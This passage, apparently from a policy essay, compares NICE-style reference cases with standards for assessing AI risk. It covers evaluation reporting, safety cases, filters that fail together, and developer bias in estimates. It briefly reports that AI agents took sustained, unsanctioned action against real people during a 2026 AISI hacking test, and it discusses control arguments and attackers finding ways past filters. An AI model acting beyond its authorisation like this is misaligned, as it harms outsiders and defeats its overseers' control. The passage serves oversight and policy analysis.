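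Better evidence comes from experiments at scientific journals, although they concern animal studies and clinical trials rather than economic models. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal research into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to fill in a checklist saying where in the paper each item appeared, but nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. No accepted paper in either group met the full guidelines, and reporting improved on only one of 38 points, how the animals were kept.

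Without that comparison, a checklist may improve only the appearance of reporting. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* looked at 250 animal studies from 2018, three of which came with a completed checklist. The claims on those checklists did not always match the papers.

Stricter journals have done better. The Nature journals made a checklist compulsory during revision in 2013. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) found that the share of animal studies reporting four key safeguards against bias rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 181, while similar papers in other journals hardly changed. In a small randomised trial, *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a specialist spent about an hour and a half checking eight items in each manuscript,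 then sent the authors specific requests. Revised manuscripts reported 7.0 of the eight items adequately, against 5.7 without the specialist. Asking ordinary peer reviewers to check reporting guideline items made no difference in the 421 manuscripts covered by *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*.

An AI regulator would need trained staff to check each report against the checklist and return any that are incomplete. It would receive far fewer reports than a journal does.

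### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

The closest AI counterpart to CHEERS is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Under these criteria, a developer should explain which threat a test is relevant to, give a sample question, describe how it got the best performance out of the model, and compare the model's scores with those of human experts. The developer should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean.

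Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions, which is the information recorded in the last field of the assumption register.

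The omissions made some results hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not whether the model was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the rest. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison isn't exact. The three reports date from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues think reporting has been improving.

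STREAM doesn't cover tests that a developer ran but didn't report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would cover these, and also whether the developer tested the version of the model it released. Neither standard covers the later steps of a risk model, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, so a regulator would still need something like the assumption register for those.

### Confidentiality and tiered disclosure

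Some of this information is dangerous to publish. An attacker could learn from a detailed model of a biological attack which step most often fails and how an AI system might help with it. Other details, such as how a developer gets the best performance out of its AI model, may be valuable to competitors.

The workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts. They would share general findings widely and keep detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. For a biological risk model, the tiers might be:

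| Reader | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Public | The kinds of harm considered, the main assumptions in general terms, the range of results and who checked them |
| Vetted outside reviewers | Test questions, experts' anonymised answers and the methods used, without the most dangerous details |
| Regulator | The full register and a working copy of the model |

As a check on the public tier, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give any sensitive detail it withholds to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in its report. For sample questions, Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out only the most sensitive parts, such as the name of a pathogen.

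Something similar already happens. In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, a week's access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 with the interface's filters on biological content switched off. SecureBio published its own findings, including that the model outscored all the human experts on its tests of biological knowledge. Readers could learn this from someone other than OpenAI without seeing the questions.

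Developers may still hesitate to tell a regulator about a danger they haven't fixed, in case someone sues them over it. Workshop participants discussed legal protection for companies that report such risks in good faith.

HTA bodies have long handled secrets, most of them commercial. Companies often offer the health service confidential discounts, and NICE blacks out figures that would reveal them, so outsiders may be unable to reproduce the cost per QALY that the committee used. More secrecy is justified in some AI cases, because a leaked model of a biological attack could harm the public, whereas a leaked discount mostly harms the company.

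The best-known legal dispute over access concerned a model that NICE relied on. NICE had approved the Alzheimer's drug Aricept for only some patients. It gave the manufacturer, Eisai, a read-only copy of the cost-effectiveness model, so Eisai could not change the inputs to test the result. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to release a fully working version. The court accepted that NICE was already unusually open, but found that companies without the working model were at a serious disadvantage in challenging it. According to Legal Action Group's summary of the ruling, administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh fairness.

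The court gave Eisai and the other organisations consulted 42 days from when they received the model, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE failed to get permission to appeal further and accepted that it must release working models on request.

In AI the roles are reversed, because the developer has the model and the regulator and public want to see it. The ruling gives them no right to it, but the court's reasoning applies to any model that people need to check. In the power company example, ten extra groups would add €30 million to the uplift of €40 million, and a success rate of 5% instead of 3% would add €40 million. A reader with only a list of these separate effects would add them up and get €110 million. Running the model with both changes gives €130 million, because the extra groups also succeed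 more often.

### Full disclosure of a bad analysis

A developer could satisfy every rule above and still choose a misleading analysis. In the power company example, it could openly choose the comparator that cuts its uplift from €40 million to €10 million. It could also choose a poor test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight developers and found that models quickly reach the top scores on the most common public tests, and that the tests' implications for real risk are uncertain. A developer could describe such a test fully and still tell the regulator little about the danger.

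Supporters of reporting standards can reply that disclosure lets others correct an analysis. OpenAI's report on o3 gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same 59% score on a virology test, which suggested no progress. The report disclosed that the models had to pick only one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later used the harder format it recommends, in which a model must find all the correct answers. Reed and colleagues report that o3 then scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who knew the format OpenAI used could understand why the difference had not appeared in the first result.

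This example is also a reason not to prescribe a method too soon. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out. A regulator writing a reference case a few months earlier might have chosen the easier format, and every developer would then have had to use it for its main result.

But the correction came after the report, and it required an outside team with the test and access to both models. Publishing an assumption does little good if nobody has the time or means to try another. A regulator could address this by requiring developers to rerun their models with inputs it supplies, such as a world without AI as the comparator. If it sent every developer the same inputs, it would already be using a simple reference case, though one it could revise whenever it learned something new.

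## The case against a standard risk estimate

Even a simple reference case assumes that regulators should ask developers for a risk estimate. Some researchers would rather have developers argue that their systems are safe and have reviewers challenge those arguments. Others think a single probability is a poor way to describe harms that have never happened. Neither group has discussed the kind of reference case that HTA bodies use, but their views suggest several reasons not to write one for AI yet.

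### What goes into a safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues at GovAI gave an early account of how AI developers could use safety cases, a method from nuclear power and aviation. They divide a safety case into four parts, which the table illustrates with invented details for the power company example.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, or main claim | Defines "safe enough" | The system adds less than €50 million a year to expected damage |
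| Argument | Explains why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective | Attackers usually fail at one difficult step, and the system can't help them with it |
| Evidence | Supports the argument | The system failed at that step in all 100 attempts on a simulated network |
| Scope, or setting | States when the argument holds | Access only through the developer's own service, for one year |

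A regulator would normally set the objective, and the developer would choose the argument. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Here, the reviewer might point out that 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. The simulated network might also have been harder to break into than a real one, or attackers might know a route that avoids the difficult step. If the developer has no good answer, it has to run better tests, change the system or restrict who can use it.

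The example is an inability argument, in which the developer argues that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if someone tried to make it. Buhl and colleagues describe three alternatives, which are to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm (control), that the system reliably avoids causing harm although it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). In 2024, only inability arguments had fairly well-established methods, and Buhl and colleagues expected these arguments to stop working as systems improved. This is already happening in hacking, since two models released in April 2026 completed the 32-step simulated attack described earlier.

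The history of safety cases is an argument against prescribed methods. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to demonstrate safety by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics said that this approach didn't encourage companies to examine thoroughly how safe their systems were. An AI developer that only had to complete a reference case might likewise stop looking for dangers once it had done the required calculation.

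Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit frontier AI better than specific rules on how to assess risk, because rules could go out of date and lock in poor methods, and regulators know less about the systems than developers do. Only a handful of well-resourced companies would have to bear the cost of safety cases. But Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that rules are easier to apply consistently and for outsiders to scrutinise. Critics in other industries say that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

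Safety cases are also hard to compare. One developer might argue that its system can't complete a step, and another that its filters would stop anyone who tried. A regulator could accept both arguments and still not know which system was more dangerous.

### How practice has moved since 2024

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced work on safety cases in August 2024. It planned to start by sketching the arguments and evidence that particular safety methods would need, and to look for weaknesses in those sketches. That November it published a template for arguing that a system lacks dangerous hacking abilities, and in May 2025 it published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. Since then, its blog has mostly covered tests of models and safeguards.

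Developers have mostly published company-wide safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy, and every policy in the original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. A developer can build a safety case on a threshold, but Buhl and colleagues would also require the developer to explain why a system below the threshold is safe enough.

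In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Buhl and colleagues had mainly discussed the decision to release a system, so OpenAI's proposal would move the documentation earlier.

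AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge during development. AISI wants to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to impose requirements. The method is still unsettled. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses ideas from safety engineering to rethink the method's foundations, and the paper's case study still builds on theoretical sketches.

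Reviewers also need access to the systems, because a safety case whose claims no reviewer can test is little more than the developer's own opinion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British regulation, including the lack of powers to obtain access, independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release.

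### Separating ignorance from probability

Experts often state the probability of an AI catastrophe, or P(doom), as a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that such a number mixes up randomness and ignorance.

Lohn gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But the unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the probability could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1.

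An expert on AI risk can answer in the same way, with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the harm will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Then:

Belief = *C*; Plausibility = *C* + *I*; probability = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 claims to know everything relevant and thinks the harm unlikely. An expert who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 admits to knowing almost nothing. Both answers give a probability of 25%, but Plausibility is 25% for the first and 99.7% for the second. The formula for probability is debatable, because an expert who knows almost nothing might do better to start from how often similar events have happened. Still, a regulator would want to know which of the two experts gave the estimate.

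To see how the method combines experts' answers, suppose two experts consider whether criminals will use a new AI system to shut down a power company within a year. Expert A answers 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and expert B answers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Each cell in the table is the product of one of A's numbers and one of B's.

| | B: it will happen (0.3) | B: it won't (0.2) | B: don't know (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
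| A: it will happen (0.1) | 0.03, will | 0.02, conflict | 0.05, will |
| A: it won't (0.6) | 0.18, conflict | 0.12, won't | 0.30, won't |
| A: don't know (0.3) | 0.09, will | 0.06, won't | 0.15, don't know |

The cells for "will" add up to 0.17, those for "won't" to 0.48 and those for conflict to 0.20. Lohn explains two ways to handle the conflict. Yager's rule treats it as ignorance, so Belief is 0.17 and Plausibility is 0.17 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.52. Dempster's rule removes it and divides everything else by 1 − 0.20 = 0.8, which gives a Belief of 0.21 and a Plausibility of 0.40.

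Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same reports. It works more like an average and gives a Belief of 0.19 and a Plausibility of 0.62. A regulator that refused any system with a Plausibility above 0.5 would accept this one under Dempster's rule and refuse it under the other two.

Lohn admits that some combinations produce paradoxes. For example, one expert might be 99% certain that the main danger is phishing and 1% that it is ransomware, while another is 99% certain that it is espionage and 1% that it is ransomware. Dempster's rule would combine these judgements into complete certainty that the main danger is ransomware, because it is the only answer they share. A regulator that adopted these measures would have to prescribe a combining rule, much as it would for probabilities.

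Lohn also mentions other tools, such as probability boxes, which put upper and lower limits on a probability distribution. Ordinary distributions, like the ones NICE asks for, give more information than a single figure, but Lohn thinks the evidence rarely justifies the shape they impose on the uncertainty. The objection is strongest for unprecedented catastrophes. It is weaker for ordinary cyber intrusions, which Lohn notes are common enough for statistics.

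Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn concedes that the two extra answers may be no more accurate than probabilities. A reference case could require all three, so the objection is to relying on one number, not to using a common format.

### Dangers that are not on the list

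The models that produce the numbers are also open to doubt, because a standard method needs a list of scenarios, and any such list is bound to be incomplete for a general-purpose AI system. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI systems can also fail in ways that hide the errors in their output. During a routine test of hacking abilities in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A list of scenarios based on criminals and hostile states would have left out harm from the test itself.

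A risk total based on an incomplete list of scenarios will tend to be too low. If the listed scenarios add €40 million a year in harm and the regulator's limit is €50 million, one missing scenario worth €15 million puts the system over the limit. A system whose listed scenarios already add €60 million stays over the limit even if more sources of harm are found. The estimate is therefore a better reason to block a release than to allow one. Jackson and colleagues similarly think lower bounds can help compare safeguards but are less suitable for setting thresholds or assuring safety.

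The problem affects every estimate built from scenarios, even when the developer chooses them. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios, so even an incomplete official list might be an improvement. But a compulsory list can lead all developers to miss the same danger. If five developers make their own lists, one may include a danger that the other four missed, but comparing their results won't reveal an omission from the regulator's list if all five copied it.

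Like risk estimates, safety cases can miss scenarios when they rely on a list of dangerous abilities the system lacks. Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every scenario for a system people can use in open-ended ways. However, some arguments don't need a complete list. For example, keeping a system on a computer with no outside connection protects other networks even from attacks nobody has thought of. A reviewer can also reject a safety case because it covers too little, whereas a missing scenario adds nothing to a total risk estimate.

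### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Jackson and colleagues note that attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, and sometimes during a single attack. Most risk models, however, describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence.

In the power company example, twenty groups each have a 3% chance of success with the AI system, so expected damage is €60 million a year, or €40 million more than without AI. Now assume that the groups attack at an even rate and that better defences cut the chance to 1% after three months. Expected damage is:

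(5 × 0.03 + 15 × 0.01) × €100 million = €30 million

The system then adds only €10 million. If the defences stay the same but attackers learn to use the system better, and their chance doubles to 6% after six months, the figure is:

(10 × 0.03 + 10 × 0.06) × €100 million = €90 million

The system then adds €70 million. A fixed model's estimates could therefore be too high or too low, and a regulator that tried to correct for this by adding a safety margin to every estimate would penalise some systems unfairly.

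Modellers can include these reactions, but each one needs more inputs, and there is little good data for most of those inputs. A simpler solution is for the reference case to prescribe a few variations, such as unchanged defences and defences that improve after six months. NICE does something similar when it asks what happens if a drug's effect fades.

Safety cases go out of date for the same reasons. An argument that a filter blocks all known tricks fails when somebody finds a new one. Buhl and colleagues therefore state when the argument expires. Their sample safety case allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompting and tools, as well as some further training. Once the system exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. A regulator could attach the same condition to a standard estimate.

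### Safeguards that fail together

The common assumption that inputs are independent can make a set of safeguards look much stronger than it is. Imagine that a developer uses one filter to check what users ask and another to check what the system answers, and that each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the filters fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attempts. If the same attempts get past both, they miss 10% and the second filter adds no protection. Between these extremes:

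P(both fail) = 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between the failures.

| Correlation | Both filters fail | Successes in 1,000 harmful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The rate could also fall below 1% if each filter tended to catch what the other missed. Assuming this would be risky if the developer had built both filters from the same AI model, or if attackers could keep trying until they found wording that got past both. A third filter of the same kind would cut the rate to 0.1% if all three failed independently, but the worst case would still be 10%.

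The abilities of AI systems are also linked. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that is good at writing malicious software and so is likely to be good at avoiding detection. But they warn that modelling such links can require new inputs so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

This is a strong objection to a method that requires developers to assume independence, because they would all be likely to make the same error in the same direction. It is a much weaker objection to estimates in general, because a safety case with the sentence "if the first filter fails, the second will catch the attempt" may rest on the same assumption. Readers are more likely to overlook the assumption there than in a calculation.

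A regulator could also ask how correlated the two filters' failures would have to be to change the verdict. If the regulator allowed at most 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, the developer would pass only if the correlation was below about 0.11. The developer would then have to test both filters together to show that their failures were nearly independent. This is more useful than arguing about whether the true success rate is 1% or 10%.

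### Precise numbers from uncertain inputs

An estimate of €40 million usually looks more certain than it is. It might be the product of three inputs, with experts 90% sure that each is within a factor of three of their best guess. If the errors are independent and the ranges are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result is about €6 million to €270 million, a factor of 3^√3 ≈ 6.7 in each direction. If all three inputs are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 27, which widens the range to about €1.5 million to €1.1 billion.

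Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detailed models would help when data are so poor. Extra detail could create a false sense of accuracy, and simpler models might give steadier results. Participants saw value in combining weak sources of evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. This is a reason to report ranges or broad bands, and a reference case could require either. But a compulsory figure might attract more trust than a voluntary one, because officials and journalists would use it to rank developers even if the ranges overlapped almost completely.

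Safety cases can also involve precise numbers. In the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that the yearly probability of an event killing at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. If no such event occurs in *n* years, the 95% upper limit on its yearly probability is about 3 ÷ *n*. It would take some 30 million years to show this by observation alone, so the developer would need a model. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use vaguer objectives, such as "no unacceptable risk", and later ones to measure risk more directly. The vaguer wording avoids false precision, but two reviewers could disagree about what it requires.

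### A standard estimate as evidence in a safety case

A regulator can use both an estimate and an argument. NICE lets companies submit other analyses alongside the reference case, and Jackson, Lohn and colleagues describe risk models and safety cases as complementary. A risk model can identify the routes to harm and estimate their probability and severity, and the safety case can organise this evidence into an argument about whether to release the system.

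In the power company example, the standard estimate of €40 million would be one piece of evidence that the system adds less than €50 million a year. The developer would then have to argue that missing scenarios, adaptation and correlated failures would together add less than €10 million. That would be difficult given the figures above, since the estimate could rise to €70 million just from attackers using the system better. The reviewer would have a specific calculation to criticise, and the regulator could still compare the €40 million with other developers' results.

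This arrangement answers most of the objections, but not the one to making a single model compulsory. Jackson and colleagues warn that one model may give distorted answers if regulators use it for different questions. Deciding whether a system exceeds a threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while choosing between safeguards requires an accurate account of how each one reduces harm. This is one reason their workshop favoured several models. Climate scientists and epidemiologists also combine models, but they can weight each one by how well it has predicted events, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. A regulator could still require two or three standard models and report their results separately, though this would cost both it and developers more.

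A regulator could also start with the risks that researchers understand best. Buhl and colleagues suggest specific rules for those areas and safety cases for the newest systems. Regulators would then turn the best practices from safety cases into rules for later systems of similar ability. Under that approach, a regulator might prescribe an estimate for common cyber-attacks, where past incidents provide some data, and rely on safety cases for loss of control over AI systems, which has no historical parallels.

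## Do fixed methods stop companies from steering the results?

Supporters of an AI reference case expect it to stop developers from picking the assumptions that make their systems look safest. Drug companies face a similar temptation, and researchers have spent more than two decades comparing company estimates with those of people who don't profit from the result.

### Industry money and published results

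*Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) made the largest comparison, using a registry of 8,192 analyses published between 1976 and 2021, of which 2,437 had industry funding. About 78% of the industry-funded analyses put the treatment's cost below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65% of the others.

Xie and Zhou express this gap as an odds ratio. The odds of a favourable result were 78.1 ÷ 21.9, or about 3.6, with industry funding and 65.4 ÷ 34.6, or about 1.9, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9, which rises to 2.06 after adjusting for disease, region, type of treatment and study design. Industry studies were about 1.2 times as likely to be favourable (78% against 65%), not twice as likely. At a limit of $150,000, the adjusted odds ratio was 3.34, although the gap in percentage points was slightly smaller. The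 ratio is larger there because only 7% of industry studies had results above that limit, against 19% of the others.

Companies may pay for studies of their better products. Suppose there are ten new drugs, and a fair analysis would put five of them below $50,000 per QALY. Academics study all ten, so their odds of a favourable result are 5 to 5. Companies study the five good drugs but only two of the others, so their odds are 5 to 2. The odds ratio is 2.5, which is more than Xie and Zhou found, even though nobody has skewed any assumptions. Companies may also leave disappointing studies unpublished.

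Selection probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because the gap varied with the type of study. In analyses based directly on a clinical trial, of which there were only 860, the odds ratio at $50,000 was 1.12, too close to 1 to rule out chance. In analyses based on a model, where a company has more choices to make, it was 2.16. Good methods and reporting did not remove the gap. Among the studies that the registry rated highest for quality, the odds ratio was 2.04.

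Many of these studies followed no reference case, so they can't show whether one would have narrowed the gap. Industry-funded studies were slightly more likely to use a lifetime horizon and to leave out costs to wider society. Xie and Zhou think this may be because companies follow HTA guidelines more often. If so, following the guidelines did not stop the companies' results from being more favourable.

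### Two analyses of the same drug

Comparing two estimates of the same drug, made for the same decision, is more informative. In NICE's early years, a university team usually built its own model alongside the company's. Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, could compare the two in 27 of the first 62 appraisals. The company's estimate was more favourable to the drug in 21, the same in two and less favourable in four. If neither side tended to produce more favourable estimates, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand times. Selective funding can't explain it, because both sides assessed the same product.

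Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007), in *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, looked for the source of the gap in 32 appraisals. Companies tended to estimate less benefit than the university teams did from the alternative each drug was compared with. The company's estimate was the higher one in only seven of 29 appraisals. Companies did not claim significantly more benefit for their own drugs, but they tended to estimate lower costs for them.

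An AI developer could do the same. Even if a reference case sets the comparator, such as a world without advanced AI, the developer may still have to estimate what attackers would achieve in that world. In the power company example, a developer that put each group's chance of success without AI at 2% instead of 1% would cut the uplift from €40 million a year to €20 million, without changing any claim about its own system.

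NICE began nearly all of these appraisals before it introduced its reference case in 2004, so they show the gap without a reference case. There was still a gap afterwards. Walton (2019) reviewed 146 NICE appraisals published between 2010 and 2018 and found that the academic review typically raised the company's estimate of the cost per QALY.

Similar studies cover several agencies that give companies detailed guidelines. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* (Ball, Levine and colleagues, 2022) followed 36 uses of cancer drugs through NICE and its Canadian and Australian counterparts. *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) examined 73 uses of cancer drugs in Canada. *Investigation of Differences Between Manufacturers and Public Analyses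 in Health Technology Assessment* (Hirano, Yuasa and colleagues, 2025) examined 31 drugs in Japan, where the company and a public team agree on the patients and comparators before the company starts its analysis.

| Sample | Companies' results | Reviewers' results |
|---|---|---|
| NICE, cancer drugs (Ball and colleagues) | Average of US$65,778 per QALY | Average of US$112,891 per QALY |
| Canada, the same set of drugs (Ball and colleagues) | Average of US$109,581 per QALY | Average of US$200,923 per QALY |
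| Canada, 73 uses of cancer drugs (Saluja and colleagues) | Average of $134,241 per QALY | Average low estimate of $166,382 and high estimate of $365,018 per QALY |
| Japan, 74 groups of patients (Hirano and colleagues) | 72% in the most favourable category | 43% in the most favourable category |

The differences were large enough to affect decisions. At a limit of $100,000 per QALY, 25 of the 73 Canadian cases would have passed on the companies' figures, 16 on the reviewers' low estimates, and four on their high estimates.

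Saluja and colleagues found that companies and reviewers mostly agreed about costs but disagreed about how much patients would benefit. In 50 of the 73 cases, reviewers thought the company's time horizon was too long. In some models, cancer patients survived for an implausible 30 or 40 years, which companies defended by pointing out that the analysis was supposed to cover a lifetime. Companies were using a rule meant to capture all of a drug's effects to justify counting benefits that no trial had shown.

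None of these studies proves that the reviewers were right, because they compare the companies' estimates with the reviewers', not with what later happened to patients. Saluja and colleagues think the companies are more likely to be wrong, because the reviewers are independent academics and different people review different drugs. A company that expects reviewers to raise its figure also has a reason to start low. The studies also can't show whether the reference case narrowed the gap at NICE, because the early ones counted how often the company's estimate was lower, while Ball and colleagues measured the size of the difference.

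Some evidence suggests that fixing a method reduces disputes about it. Under Japan's guidelines, the preferred quality-of-life questionnaire is the EQ-5D, which NICE also uses. Reviewers wanted the quality-of-life figures redone for two of the seven drugs whose companies used the EQ-5D, and for seven of the ten whose companies used something else. The numbers are small, and companies may have avoided the EQ-5D for conditions in which quality of life is hard to measure anyway. Hirano and colleagues, whose study Pfizer funded, instead conclude from such disputes that reviewers should be more flexible.

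NICE has also been firm about departures from its reference case. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the drug industry's trade body, collects companies' experience of appraisals. Its *CONNIE report III* counts 19 appraisals in which companies asked for exceptions, such as a discount rate of 1.5%. The committee did not fully grant the exceptions in any of them.

### What the external assessment groups find

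NICE now normally relies on the company's model alone, and an external assessment group checks that model instead of building its own. *Cenegermin for Treating Neurotrophic Keratitis* describes such a check for one eye drug. The group checked whether the submission followed NICE's methods, whether the company had interpreted its evidence properly, and whether it should have used other evidence. The group also updated the company's literature searches and changed key assumptions in the model to see how much the cost per QALY changed. After the committee published a draft decision, the group reviewed the company's new evidence.

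Some of the problems these groups find are plain errors. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed all 41 single technology appraisals (NICE's standard process for one drug) completed in 2017. Every model had gone through at least one kind of validation, but only two of the appraisals had no reported technical errors. Nineteen had between one and four, sixteen had between five and nine, and four had more than ten. Transcription errors, such as copying the wrong number into a spreadsheet, made up 29% of the total, and logic errors another 29%.

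In eight of the appraisals the errors were important enough to appear in NICE's final document. NICE recommended the drug in all eight, but that doesn't mean the errors won approval, because a committee can base its decision on the corrected figure. The errors do show that a company can work under a reference case, validate its model and still make mistakes in it. They don't prove that companies were steering the results, since a mistyped number can hurt a company as easily as help it.

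An older Australian study, *Problems with the interpretation of pharmacoeconomic analyses* (Hill, Mitchell and Henry, 2000), counted only problems that reviewers thought could significantly affect the decision. It found them in 218 of the 326 submissions that companies made between 1994 and 1997. Of the 249 problems, 154 concerned uncertainty about how well the drug worked compared with the alternative, 71 concerned the model, 15 were disagreements about which alternative to use, and nine were serious calculation errors. Hill and colleagues considered 64% of the problems avoidable. They credited Australia's intensive review with finding and correcting the problems, but doubted that many other organisations had the resources for such a review.

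*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) covers what NICE's groups did in 100 appraisals between 2009 and 2014. The groups calculated at least one new cost per QALY in 93 of the appraisals, and 798 in total. The table shows how many of the 93 reports contained each type of change.

| Type of change | Share of reports |
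|---|---|
| Correcting a clear error | 35% |
| Correcting a breach of the reference case, the scope or best practice | 18% |
| Trying a reasonable alternative where the company's choice was not clearly wrong | 89% |
| Calculating a new main result that the group preferred | 48% |

Judgement calls can matter far more than errors. In its report on the cancer drug pemetrexed, one group found an arithmetic mistake. Correcting it raised the company's figure from £33,732 to £33,817 per QALY, while all of the group's changes together raised it to £47,239.

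The reviews strongly affected what committees believed. In the 81 appraisals with a draft decision, companies had estimated that 33 drugs cost less than £20,000 per QALY. In their drafts, the committees kept only nine of these below that level, put four above it, and had no figure they preferred or found plausible for the other 20.

Where a group had done its own analyses, they clearly influenced the recommendation in 72% of drafts and 47% of final decisions. Carroll and colleagues counted an analysis as influential only if the document cited it in connection with the recommendation, so we don't know how many decisions would have gone the other way without it. The researchers worked at universities whose teams had carried out nearly a third of the reviews, although neither of the two teams that collected the data assessed its own reports.

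The groups had less influence on the final decisions, partly because companies responded to the drafts with new analyses or lower prices. Companies offered a discount after 23 of the drafts, and 15 of those drugs then got a better recommendation. A discount improves a drug's real value for money as well as the estimate of it. An AI developer could similarly respond to a critical review by restricting access to its system or strengthening the safeguards.

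Committees don't simply adopt the reviewers' figures. The maker of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes, estimated that it cost £18,883 per QALY compared with warfarin, an older drug. The reviewers ran 21 analyses of that comparison, with results as high as £62,568. After further work, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500 and recommended the drug. More recently, committees seem to have moved closer to the reviewers. According to ABPI's *CONNIE report IV*, the figure behind NICE's decision was closer to the reviewers' than to the company's in 55% of appraisals in 2023–2024, and the share has since risen to 70%.

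Reviewers also differ in what they criticise. In Ball and colleagues' sample, Canadian reviewers criticised the company's time horizon in 44% of cases and NICE's reviewers did so in 8%, even though companies generally gave NICE longer horizons. NICE's reviewers more often criticised the survival projections themselves, which they did in 69% of cases. The three national agencies made the same recommendation for only 39% of the drug uses.

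Reviewers who work from a company's model are also limited in what they can change. Saluja and colleagues found that Canadian reviewers shortened the time horizon in 49 of the 50 cases where they objected to it. The reviewers found problems with the structure of five models but reworked only two, because an input is much easier to replace than a structure.

### Choices that stay open under a reference case

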